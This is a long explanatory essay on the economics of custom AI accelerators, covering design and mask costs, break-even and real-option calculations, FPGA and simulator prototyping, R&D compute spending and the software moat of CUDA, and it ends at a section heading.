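A company that wants a specialised chip pays for most of the engineering before it knows whether the chip works. It recovers the money later through cheaper computation, so the project pays for itself only if the company can run enough work on the chip before general-purpose chips catch up.

### Where the money goes

In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) modelled the cost of data-centre accelerators from salaries, vendors' prices and their own experience of designing chips. They estimated that developing a neural network chip with 16-nanometre technology would cost $8.6 million, including $5.7 million for masks.

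The rest went on people, tools and parts. The engineers who turned the circuit's code into a layout used software whose licence cost $20,000 a month, more than they earned. Ready-made blocks also needed licences, such as $775,000 for the signalling circuit of a PCI Express link, which connects a chip to the rest of a computer. Designing the package that protects the chip and connects it to a board added $105,000.

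These are prices from late 2016 for a simple design that repeats one accelerator several times and needs only 30 person-months of front-end work. A large AI chip takes far more people. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) puts the cost of a new design at hundreds of millions of dollars, with up to 70 percent of the effort going into verification. Engineers verify a design by running tens of thousands of tests on a simulated chip, many with random inputs, and comparing the results with a reference model. For some circuits they also prove mathematically that the circuit obeys a rule for every possible input. To limit this work, most companies write only 20 to 30 percent of a chip's code from scratch and reuse or license the rest.

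The first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Engineers can sometimes repair a small fault by changing only the wiring layers to connect spare gates they placed on the chip in advance. A serious fault requires new verification, a new layout and usually a full set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars on a leading process. Each version also takes 8 to 12 weeks to manufacture before anyone can test it.

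### Estimates for the newest processes

The most widely cited estimate for designing a 2-nanometre chip is $725 million, from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, attributes $314 million of that to software and $154 million to verification, which leaves $257 million for everything else. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer* reports an earlier IBS estimate of about $300 million for a 7-nanometre chip, with 40 percent of it for software.

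IBS assumed a fairly large chip and a company that owns no earlier designs, develops everything itself and uses no AI tools. Few real projects fit those assumptions. Shilov points out that start-ups license what they can and large firms reuse what they have, although a large firm may spend billions on a whole family of chips. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) also gives a figure of $725 million, crediting a newspaper's supply-chain sources. This is identical to the older IBS estimate, so it is probably not a separate measurement.

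The evidence for 2025 and 2026 therefore suggests that a large chip on a leading process costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it doesn't support a much more precise estimate. Smaller projects on older processes cost far less, and Taalas puts its single-model chip at about $30 million. The calculations below use $500 million as a round figure for a leading chip.

Engineering costs of $500 million add $5,000 to the cost of each chip if a company makes 100,000 of them, and $100 if it makes five million. TrendForce reports a price of $30,000 per wafer. A wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest chips, so the silicon costs about $500 per chip before losses to defects, and a company that makes few chips is paying mostly for engineering.

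### How much work a chip needs

Let W be the cost of doing a certain amount of work on general-purpose chips, including the chips, electricity and buildings. A new chip that does the work s times more cheaply brings this down to W/s, but the company also has to pay the development cost, F. The new chip saves money if

```
W/s + F < W,   which means   W > F / (1 − 1/s)
```

| Cost advantage s | Work needed if F = $500 million | Work needed if F = $30 million |
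|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $2.5 billion | $150 million |
| 2 | $1 billion | $60 million |
| 4 | $667 million | $40 million |
| 10 | $556 million | $33 million |
| 100 | $505 million | $30 million |

Raising the advantage from 4 to 100 lowers the threshold by only a quarter, because the work always has to be worth at least F. The threshold is much higher when the advantage is small. Dally and colleagues estimated that a dedicated chip could be at most 23 percent more efficient than a GPU at 16-bit matrix multiplication. If that were the only difference in cost, a $500 million chip would need $2.7 billion of work to break even.

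Khazraee and colleagues use a simpler version, the "two-for-two rule". An accelerator at least breaks even if the existing computation costs more than twice as much as developing the accelerator, and the accelerator does the same work for less than half the cost. In their example, YouTube spends $30 million a year on converting videos and could develop a chip for $10 million. If the chip halved the cost of the work (s = 2), YouTube would spend $15 million on converting videos in the first year and $10 million on development, saving $5 million.

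W covers only the work that the chip can take over. If 40 percent of a company's computing suits the chip, its total computing bill has to be at least two and a half times the threshold for the chip to pay back.

### When an older process is the better choice

A newer manufacturing process raises both the advantage and the development cost. It pays if the extra saving, W × (1/s for the old process − 1/s for the new one), exceeds the extra development cost. Khazraee and colleagues' figures for their neural network chip give these ranges:

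| Process | Development cost | Advantage over a GPU | Cheapest if the work would cost this much on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $3.3 million | 175× | $3.3 million to $326 million |
| 28 nm | $4.3 million | 397× | $326 million to $2.9 billion |
| 16 nm | $8.6 million | 989× | Over $2.9 billion |

Moving from 40 to 28 nanometres costs another $1 million but saves only 0.3 percent of the GPU bill, because the 40-nanometre chip already eliminates more than 99 percent of it. Khazraee and colleagues conclude that researchers can make a sound idea look unaffordable by assuming the newest process. They add that cheaper development would let a company replace its chips more often as the software changes.

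The argument for an older process depends on the specialised chip having such a large advantage over a GPU that it can afford to lose some of it. The baseline was an NVIDIA K20X, a GPU without matrix circuits, and current GPUs leave a specialised chip much less room for improvement. If the older process offered an advantage of 2 and the newer one 4, the newer one would save another 25 percent of W, which would justify an extra $200 million in development cost for anyone whose W exceeds $800 million.

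### How long a lead lasts

General-purpose chips keep improving while engineers design the specialised one. Suppose the new chip will be s times cheaper to use than the general-purpose chips on sale when the design starts, and those chips get better by a factor of g each year. They catch up after t years, when g multiplied by itself t times equals s:

```
t = ln s / ln g
```

With s = 4 and g = 1.4, the lead lasts 4.1 years, and a two-year design period uses up about half of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI hardware improves by around 30 percent a year, which puts g at about 1.3. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) found a similar rate for GPUs running games, which became four to six times faster over six years, or 26 to 35 percent a year.

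| Annual improvement of general-purpose chips | Length of a fourfold lead | Left after a two-year design |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (CPUs, 2000–2004) | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 40% | 4.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 30% (AI hardware, Epoch AI) | 5.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 8% (CPUs, 2008–2013) | 18 years | 16 years |

The lead also shrinks throughout the chip's working life, which makes the simple break-even rule too optimistic. Suppose a company's work costs $1 billion a year on rented GPUs when the design starts, with prices following the 30 percent rate, and its own chip will do the same work for $250 million a year. From the end of year two until the GPUs catch up, renting would cost $1.3 billion and using its own chips would cost $820 million. The chip's cost advantage over that period averages only 1.6 times, although it was designed to be fourfold. The $480 million saving doesn't quite cover a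 development cost of $500 million.

A company would do better than this if its workload were growing, and worse if it needed a second tape-out. At 30 percent a year, a three-month delay reduces the advantage by about 6 percent.

### Why slower progress favours specialisation

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, use the same race to explain why specialised chips were rare for decades and then spread. In their model, a buyer can spend a fixed sum either on one specialised chip, whose performance stays constant, or on a series of general-purpose processors, each better than the last. T is the number of years for which the series would last. The specialised chip wins if it does more work in that time, which requires a speed-up of at least

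```
(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT),   where r = ln(1 + annual improvement)
```

T depends on the price of the specialised chip, and so on the number of chips, N, that share its development cost:

```
T = (m/2) × (1 + F / (κN))
```

Here m is how long a buyer keeps each general-purpose processor, which they set at four years, and κ is the manufacturing cost of either kind of chip, about $50. They took F to be $30 million, for a design on an older process. The division by two reflects their assumption that development and other fixed costs double the price of a general-purpose processor. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics supplied the rates of improvement, 48 percent a year in 2000–2004 and 8 percent in 2008–2013. The table shows how many chips a maker would have to produce, with the values of T that their formula implies:

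| Speed-up from specialisation | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 (T = 16 years) | 15,000 (T = 82 years) |
| 10× | 167,000 (T = 9 years) | 27,000 (T = 46 years) |
| 2× | 1,000,000 (T = 3 years) | 81,000 (T = 17 years) |

A specialised chip twice as fast as a general-purpose processor needed a million buyers to pay back its cost when processors were improving quickly, and 81,000 after improvement slowed. At Epoch AI's improvement rate of 30 percent, and with the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives about 430,000. The cost of rewriting software raises the number of buyers needed in every case.

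The direction of the result is more convincing than the numbers, since nobody uses a chip for 82 years. The model also describes someone who needs one processor at a time, such as the owner of a personal computer, Thompson and Spanuth's base case. A data centre can buy twenty general-purpose processors at once instead of one every four years, so the break-even rule for W suits it better.

Thompson and Spanuth expect the shift to special-purpose chips to reinforce itself. Sales of general-purpose processors pay for their improvement, so each group of users that leaves slows the improvement and gives others a reason to follow. They also point to the rising cost of factories. One for the next process cost about $7 billion, and the number of companies with leading-edge factories fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016. Large, stable applications such as neural networks would get fast custom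 chips, while users with small or rapidly changing workloads would have to stay on processors that hardly improve.

But they count GPUs as specialised. Among AI chips, the GPU is now the general-purpose option, and it has a large market to finance improvements. A company that designs a chip for neural networks today is competing with hardware that improves by 30 percent a year rather than 8.

### The accelerator wall

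Slower progress in transistors also holds back specialised chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the datasheets of 2,613 CPUs and GPUs to model how much faster a chip should become from more and better transistors alone. They divided the actual improvement by this amount and called the result the chip specialisation return, which measures what designers gained from better circuits, algorithms and software.

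Bitcoin mining, which repeats one fixed calculation, is the clearest case. Between 2012 and 2016, mining ASICs became 510 times faster for the same silicon area. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7. The large, one-time gain from specialisation had come earlier, when miners moved from CPUs to ASICs. Video decoders became up to 64 times faster, but the best of them used their transistors less effectively than the oldest one in the comparison. 16-nanometre GPUs had about the same return from specialisation as 65-nanometre ones.

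Neural networks on FPGAs were an exception. Their specialisation return rose by up to six times within a few years on similar chips, because researchers were still finding better ways to run them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the gains to level off as the field matured. They estimated that if 5 nanometres were the last manufacturing process, chips made with it would run image-recognition networks only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster than the best FPGAs of the time. Those limits are out of date, since AMD's MI455X already combines 2- and 3-nanometre parts, but the same reasoning applies whichever process is the last.

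This qualifies Thompson and Spanuth's argument. When transistors improve slowly, the first specialised chip keeps its lead for longer, but its successors improve on it less. The owner of a good accelerator then has little reason to pay $500 million for the next one unless the algorithm has changed.

### Avoiding the supplier's margin

A buyer can also save money with a chip that is no better than a GPU, because NVIDIA charges far more for a GPU than it costs to produce. An analysis of custom AI chips on the website Live in the Future puts NVIDIA's gross margin on a data-centre GPU at 81 percent, so a $30,000 GPU would cost about $5,700 to produce. The exact figure is uncertain.

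Suppose GPU purchases make up 60 percent of a company's computing costs, and electricity, buildings and everything else make up the other 40. If the company could produce an identical chip at cost, the 60 would fall to 11.4 and the total from 100 to 51.4. Each dollar would then buy 1.95 times as much computing, with no technical improvement in the chip. The savings would recover $500 million on work that would have cost about $1 billion with purchased GPUs.

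The saving is mostly a transfer from the supplier to the buyer. It doesn't produce more computation per watt or per square millimetre of silicon, and two companies now pay for engineering that one could have done. NVIDIA's margin is also not all profit, because the company has to fund its chip designs and software from it. Most buyers also hire a partner that charges its own margin. For example, OpenAI signed an agreement with Broadcom in October 2025 for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

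A supplier can shrink or remove this advantage by cutting its prices, whereas a technical advantage lasts until competitors build something better. If NVIDIA halved the price in the example, the advantage would fall to 1.36 and the buyer would need $1.9 billion of work to recover its development cost. The project might still be worthwhile, since having a credible alternative helps the buyer negotiate cheaper GPUs.

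### Whether AI tools lower the cost

The best-known attempt to automate part of chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which arranges a chip's large blocks, such as memories. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2021. A neural network places one block at a time and receives a score at the end, based on how long the wires are and how crowded the layout is. It learns which positions lead to good scores by making many attempts and practicing on earlier chips. The paper reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google has used it for several generations of TPUs.

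Other researchers disputed the comparison. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt missing parts of the method in 2023 and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, and a commercial tool often produced better layouts than the rebuilt method. Igor Markov, who works for the toolmaker Synopsys, argued that nobody outside Google could reproduce the original results because those results relied on confidential chip designs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not first trained the method on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped the training too soon.

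Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work, but it doesn't show whether another method would have done as well for less money. The dispute has limited bearing on development cost, because arranging blocks is a small part of the job and better layouts don't make masks cheaper. As in Amdahl's law, the saving from improving one part is limited by that part's share of the total. In the IBS estimate, halving the cost of verification would save $77 million of the $725 million, or 11 percent. Halving the software cost as well would bring the saving to 32 percent.

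Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows engineers using AI tools in more stages of chip design, but no measured fall in total cost. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to code, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. The company's ordinary design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage of the design process. Wong and colleagues report that AI increasingly helps engineers compare possible architectures, a task that suits it because software can score each option for speed, power and area.

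They also report that chip complexity grows by about 50 percent a year and designers' productivity by about 20 percent, so the effort per chip rises by a quarter each year and doubles in about three years. AI would have to more than double the growth in productivity to keep that effort constant. Toolmakers may also keep some of the savings. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold over 85 percent of the market, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Creative Strategies' analysis for investors, *Agentic EDA and the Next Revenue Layer in Chip Design*, presents AI agents as a way for Cadence and Synopsys to earn more from each customer, but lists customers' own tools and open-source software among the risks.

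Saving time could be worth more than saving labour. In the earlier example, a two-year design saved the company $480 million before development costs. If the design took nine months, as OpenAI's did, the chip would start work with a larger lead and keep that lead for longer, raising the saving to just over $1 billion. That increase is more than the $500 million development budget. However, OpenAI had Broadcom's help, so we can't tell from its schedule how much of the time saving came from AI tools.

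## What an experiment costs in software and in hardware

A company can calculate when a new chip will break even only if it already knows which computation the chip should do. Researchers find that out by experiment, and most of their ideas fail. Testing an idea that fails usually wastes hours or days of someone's time in software, but can waste months or years if the idea has to be built as a circuit.

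### One idea in both loops

Suppose a researcher wants to store a language model's weights in four bits each, with a separate scale factor for every 32 weights instead of every 64. Smaller groups should lose less accuracy to rounding, but they need twice as many scale factors. If each factor takes eight bits, the factors add 6.3 percent to the size of the weights instead of 3.1 percent.

In software, the researcher changes 64 to 32 in the program that rounds the weights, runs the model on a set of test questions and compares the score with the old one. The GPU may have no circuit for this format, but it can do ordinary arithmetic on the rounded weights. The test therefore shows how accurate the format is, although the model runs no faster. The test might take an hour on a small model. If the score falls, the researcher undoes the edit and tries something else.

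In hardware, engineers first change the description of the arithmetic circuit so that it applies a scale factor after every 32 products. They verify the new circuit, lay out its gates and wires, and check that every signal still arrives within its clock cycle. After tape-out, they wait 8 to 12 weeks for the chips, mount them on boards, write the software that drives them, and measure speed and power. If the result disappoints them, they return to the circuit description and later pay for new masks.

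According to Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, a chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, though today's largest chips cost more. OpenAI designed its chip in nine months with Broadcom's help. Manufacturing takes only about a tenth of a two-year project, so speeding up design and verification would save more time than speeding up manufacturing.

The software test measures the format's accuracy but not the energy that a circuit for it would save. A sensible company therefore tests accuracy first and designs circuits only for the formats that pass.

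Software also produced most of the early improvements in Dally and colleagues' gene-comparison project. One day of GPU programming made the computation 25 times more energy-efficient than on a CPU, while two months of FPGA work added only another factor of four.

### Fifty tries

If one idea in 50 succeeds, and each try is independent of the others, a researcher needs 50 tries on average. About half of researchers would succeed within 35 tries, but about one in ten would need more than 114.

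| Time per try | Average time to success | Time for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 100 days | 228 days |
| Two months | 8.3 years | 19 years |
| Two years | 100 years | 228 years |

The FPGA version of the gene comparison took two months, and Hooker's range for a new chip starts at two years.

Hiring more people shortens the search but doesn't reduce its cost. Ten teams that each try a different idea every two months would need an average of 5.5 rounds, or 11 months, to find one that works. They would pay for 55 tries instead of 50, because the other teams are still working on their ideas when one succeeds. If each try required a $30 million chip, the search would cost about $1.6 billion.

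Researchers learn from their failures, so real tries aren't independent, and this makes a short loop even more valuable. In 100 days, a programmer can finish 50 two-day tries, while a team with a two-month loop finishes one and is partway through its second, so the team has far fewer chances to correct a mistaken assumption.

### When faster hardware makes experiments cheaper

These figures apply to software tests that run quickly, but many AI experiments are slow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which is longer than the FPGA project took. When an experiment is mostly waiting for a computer, a faster machine can shorten it, even one that is harder to program.

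Let h be the hours of programming that an experiment needs on a GPU and r the hours it takes to run. A special machine runs it s times faster but takes k times as long to program. The total time is h + r on the GPU and kh + r/s on the special machine, so the special machine is quicker if

```
r × (1 − 1/s) > (k − 1) × h
```

Take ten hours of GPU programming, a special machine that takes four times as long to program, and a fivefold gain in running speed:

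| Running time on the GPU | Total on the GPU | Total on the special machine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 30 hours | 44 hours |
| 37.5 hours | 47.5 hours | 47.5 hours |
| 100 hours | 110 hours | 60 hours |

Counting programming time, the special machine takes longer than the GPU on an experiment that needs 20 GPU hours and less time on one that needs 100. The two break even at 37.5 GPU hours. Making the special machine infinitely fast would lower that threshold only to 30, because the researcher would still spend 30 extra hours on programming. Halving the extra programming time instead would lower it to about 19, making the special machine faster for the 20-hour experiment too. Better compilers or AI-written kernels could therefore help an experimenter more than a faster circuit.

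The result also depends on how often the researcher reuses the program. Over n runs of the same code, the time saved on running is n times as large, while the extra programming time stays the same. In the 20-hour case, the special machine is ahead by the second run, with a total of 48 hours against 50. It therefore suits a researcher who trains one kind of network with many settings better than one who invents a new kind of layer every week and has to do the extra programming each time.

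Saving time doesn't always save money. Suppose the programmer costs $100 an hour and either kind of chip rents for $2 an hour, about the usual price of an H100 according to Epoch AI. With eight chips, the 100-hour experiment costs $2,600 on GPUs and $4,320 on the special machine, which finishes 50 hours sooner. With 1,000 chips, it costs $201,000 on GPUs and $44,000 on the special machine. Programming is a small part of the cost at that scale, so the special machine is both faster and cheaper.

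### How much computing goes into experiments

The largest AI companies run experiments on that scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the R&D spending went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

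| Company and period | R&D computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI total comes from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024. The documents included projections for the rest of the year. The reports put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but OpenAI's accounts spread research costs over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure. If it had assumed three years, its estimate of R&D spending would have been $6 billion, and final training runs would have made up about 8 percent of that.

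Epoch AI calculated the cost of the GPT-4.5 run by multiplying the number of GPUs by the running time and the hourly price. Mid-range values, such as 65,000 GPUs for 120 days at $2 an hour, give about $370 million. For most other models, it started from an estimate of the arithmetic operations in the training run, which adds uncertainty about how fully the GPUs were used. MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain because the estimate for one video model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding that family of models lowers the company's share to 12.2 percent, but Denain and Wu consider this too low because they could not also exclude the research behind those models from the total.

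The other 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D computing included generating artificial training data, training models that OpenAI never released, and running experiments. Nobody outside the company knows the proportions, but even if experiments made up only half of that 90 percent, OpenAI would have spent over $2 billion on them, more than four times the cost of its final training runs.

Companies behind the leaders may need fewer experiments, because they can read what the leaders publish or train on answers from the leaders' models. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's higher share for final training runs fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

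More recent totals show that R&D still accounts for at least about half of the computing at two leading companies, although the totals don't separate experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. For Anthropic that year, it counts $4.1 billion of training costs as R&D and estimates $2.7 billion for inference. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Better figures may follow, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development.

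Bills of this size support the case for faster hardware, but a faster chip wouldn't reduce them in proportion to its speed. Denain and Wu warn that GPUs are less busy during experiments than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If a rented GPU is idle for 30 percent of an experiment, a chip that computes five times faster makes the whole experiment only 2.3 times faster.

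Chips designed for inference can also speed up some R&D. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores, so much of the computing is inference. Generating artificial training data is also inference. A chip that can load new weights could do this work throughout a training run. A chip built for a single model could generate data from that model, but it couldn't run the updated weights that training produces.

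### The value of waiting

A programmer can undo an edit in a minute, but a company that dislikes its finished chip can't recover the two years it took or the money spent on masks and salaries. When a decision is irreversible, waiting for more information can be better than going ahead, even if the project looks profitable.

Suppose a chip costs $500 million to develop. It will save $1.2 billion over its life if AI models keep their present structure, and nothing if they change. The company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they will change in the next year, and that if they haven't changed by then, they won't. It could start now, or wait a year and build the chip only if models haven't changed. Waiting would reduce the saving to $900 million, because the chip would enter service later.

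```
start now:     0.6 × 1,200 − 500  =  $220 million
wait a year:   0.6 × (900 − 500)  =  $240 million
```

Starting now makes money on average, but waiting makes more, because the company keeps its $500 million if models change. In general, if p is the chance that models stay the same, L is the saving lost by waiting and F is the development cost, starting now is better only if

```
p × L > (1 − p) × F
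```

With the other figures unchanged, the company should start now if the chance of a change is below 37.5 percent. Between 37.5 and 58 percent, starting now would still be profitable on average, but waiting would be better. A new program that saved as much but cost only $1 million to write would be worth starting at once unless a change was almost certain, because the company would risk so little.

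Hooker reports that a chip is economically viable only if demand for it lasts more than three years. A company that starts a two-year design in early 2027 therefore has to predict what its customers will run from 2029 to 2032. Hooker observes that designers respond by choosing safe targets such as matrix multiplication and optimising for models that already have commercial uses. This makes sense for each company, but it leaves unusual ideas with poorly suited hardware, an effect Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

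Waiting helps only if the company learns something in the meantime. If it expects to know no more in a year, waiting that long would lose it $300 million of savings with no benefit. It also can't wait until all uncertainty has gone, because researchers keep inventing new models.

A more programmable chip is often a better choice. For example, one that also costs $500 million might save $1 billion if models stay the same, a sixth less than the fixed chip, but still save $500 million if they change. Its expected profit is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 − 500, or $300 million, which is more than the expected profit from either starting the fixed chip now or waiting.

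The company can also start the design and decide about manufacturing later. Masks made up about two-thirds of the budget for Khazraee and colleagues' small neural network chip, so stopping just before tape-out would have saved most of the money. On a large modern chip, masks are a much smaller share, and the company has spent most of the money on design and verification by the time it has to decide.

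### Simulators

Engineers can learn a lot about a circuit by simulating it before they make it. The simplest simulator is a formula such as the roofline model, which takes only minutes to apply. A detailed simulator is a program that works out what each part of the proposed chip does in every clock cycle. Engineers can change the simulated chip by editing a file, which makes experimenting with hardware more like experimenting with software.

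The drawback of simulating a chip in software is that it's slow. A simulator that runs 10,000 cycles a second needs about 28 hours to reproduce one second on a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second. Engineers therefore usually simulate short pieces of a program, so they can miss faults that appear only in long runs. Their estimates of power and clock speed also depend on assumptions about wiring that they can't check until the chip is laid out.

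### FPGAs

An FPGA runs the proposed circuit in real hardware. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, measured how much efficiency this sacrifices. They took circuits from public collections and university projects and used commercial design tools to turn each one into both a configuration for an Altera FPGA and a layout for an ASIC. The ASIC layouts consisted of standard cells, ready-made gates that software arranges. Both versions used 90-nanometre technology. The averages below show how many times larger, slower and more power-hungry the FPGA versions were:

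| FPGA relative to ASIC | Circuits using only lookup tables and storage bits | Circuits also using built-in multipliers and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 35× | 18× |
| Delay, fastest FPGAs on sale | 3.4× | 3.0× |
| Delay, slowest FPGAs on sale | 4.6× | 4.1× |
| Power used in switching | 14× | 7.1× |

Programmable connections account for most of the extra area. In an FPGA design that Kuon and Rose analysed, the lookup tables and storage bits took up only 3.4 percent of the area of a block and its surrounding wiring.

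The area gap varied from 17 to 54 times even among circuits that used no built-in blocks. Kuon and Rose estimated that it would shrink to about 4.7 times for a design that used all the FPGA's multipliers and memories. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and stored weights, so they should do better than the average circuit in the study if their number formats suit the built-in multipliers. The measurements are old, but in 2020 Dally and colleagues still put the usual efficiency loss from an FPGA's programmable logic at 10 to 100 times, and their own gene-comparison circuit fell within that range.

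An FPGA runs three to five times slower than the final chip, which matters little for an experiment. The second of chip time that took 28 hours to simulate would take a few seconds on an FPGA, so programmers can run complete applications and look for faults before tape-out. The area gap is a bigger problem. A design that would fill one large ASIC might need 18 to 35 FPGAs of the same size and generation, and engineers would have to divide the circuit among them. They also can't use an FPGA to measure directly how much power the ASIC will draw or how fast its clock can run.

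Dally and colleagues mention that an FPGA can have a network's weights built into its circuits as constants. A company could test part of a single-model chip this way, then replace the weights by loading a new configuration.

Microsoft used FPGAs for finished products as well as experiments. In Project Brainwave, announced in 2017, it loaded a processor designed for neural networks onto Intel FPGAs in its data centres. Programmers could run a different network by giving this processor new instructions, and Microsoft's engineers could change the processor itself, including its number formats, without making a new chip. Microsoft accepted lower efficiency than an ASIC would have offered so that it could update the hardware as research advanced.

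Companies can combine these methods so that few ideas reach the slow stages. Suppose again that one idea in 50 is good. Every good idea passes a two-day simulation, but so does one bad idea in ten, and each idea that passes gets a two-month FPGA trial. To find one good idea, the company simulates 50 ideas on average and tries about six on FPGAs. This takes 15 months, compared with more than eight years if it tried all 50 on FPGAs. The time saved depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator also rejected half of the good ideas, the search would take 28 months.

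### Changing only a few layers

A chipmaker can also make several versions of a chip by changing only some of its wiring. It prepares wafers with the transistors and lower layers in place, then adds different upper layers for each version. Older chips called mask-programmable gate arrays are made this way. Kuon and Rose cite measurements in which standard-cell ASICs were 33 to 62 percent smaller than gate arrays and 9 to 13 percent faster. The gate arrays therefore needed 1.5 to 2.6 times the area of the ASICs, far less than an FPGA needs, although Kuon and Rose caution that these figures come from only five circuits.

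The language-model chip that Liu and colleagues propose would use the same principle to replace its weights. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. At that rate, 50 successive tries would take more than eight years, so this approach suits a company that has already chosen its model by testing it on GPUs. The lower layers also limit what the company can change. New weights may need only new wiring, but a new number format could require different arithmetic circuits and a full set of masks.

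## The programs a specialised chip needs

A new accelerator can't run a neural network until programmers have written software that uses its circuits. Poor software can limit a chip to a third of its peak speed. Programmers also have to rewrite some of this software for each new generation of chips and each new kind of layer, so spending on a chip continues long after its design is finished.

### From a researcher's code to the chip

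A researcher usually writes a network in a framework, a library of ready-made operations such as PyTorch. A single line might multiply the inputs by the weights, add a constant to each result and replace negative results with zero, a step known as ReLU. Several layers of software turn that line into work for a GPU:

| Layer | What it does with the line |
|---|---|
| Framework | Breaks it into a matrix multiplication, an addition and a ReLU |
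| Compiler | May merge the three into one kernel, so that results stay on the chip between steps |
| Kernels | Divide the matrices into tiles and do the arithmetic |
| Driver | Reserves memory, loads each kernel and starts it |

Small choices in these layers determine whether a program uses a chip's special circuits. PyTorch normally runs 32-bit matrix multiplications on a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one extra line of code moves them to the matrix circuits, which round the numbers slightly and can be up to eight times faster.

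### When a kernel is missing

If the framework has no kernel for an operation on a chip, the program may stop with an error or run that step on the CPU. More often, the researcher can assemble the operation from existing kernels. This gives the correct answer, but each kernel writes its result to DRAM and the next one reads it back.

This can add a lot of overhead in attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. The network first calculates a score for every pair of tokens. A function called softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the network uses these weights to average a list of values. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) describes the standard method as three separate kernels, one for each step.

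For 8,192 tokens there are about 67 million scores, which take up 134 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. The three kernels write the scores, read them, write the weights and read those, moving 537 megabytes. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU with a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second, moving that much data takes 0.27 milliseconds. With values 128 numbers long, the matrix arithmetic takes only 0.11 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. A single kernel that kept the scores on the chip would need to move only about 8 megabytes.

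Popular chips can also lack kernels. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs perform poorly on Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this partly to a lack of tuned kernels. The same GPUs served the older DeepSeek R1 well for years because programmers kept improving its kernels.

### Why users stay with CUDA

CUDA is NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. It includes compilers, an extension of C++ for writing kernels, and libraries such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for neural networks. NVIDIA's engineers tune the libraries for each new GPU, so a PyTorch user gets much of a new chip's speed without changing any code. A competitor has to supply equivalents for everything its customers run, including programs that other developers wrote only for CUDA.

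*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives several examples from AMD's GPUs. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, can split a long text among several NVIDIA GPUs, but none of its AMD versions can do this. LMCache, which stores key-value caches outside the GPU, came as a ready-made package for CUDA, while AMD users had to compile it themselves. One of its features also relied on a library that ran only on CUDA. An engineer could fix any one of these problems, but a buyer who expects dozens of them may prefer to pay NVIDIA's margin.

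Software has held back several accelerators. Intel's Gaudi missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million, and Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told investors that difficult software was one reason. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, recall that they once gave AMD no chance of catching up with NVIDIA because AMD's software was broken, though they are now more optimistic. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for years with little success. They use this to argue that avoiding NVIDIA's margin isn't enough, but they don't trace the two companies' problems to software in particular.

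### XLA and Triton

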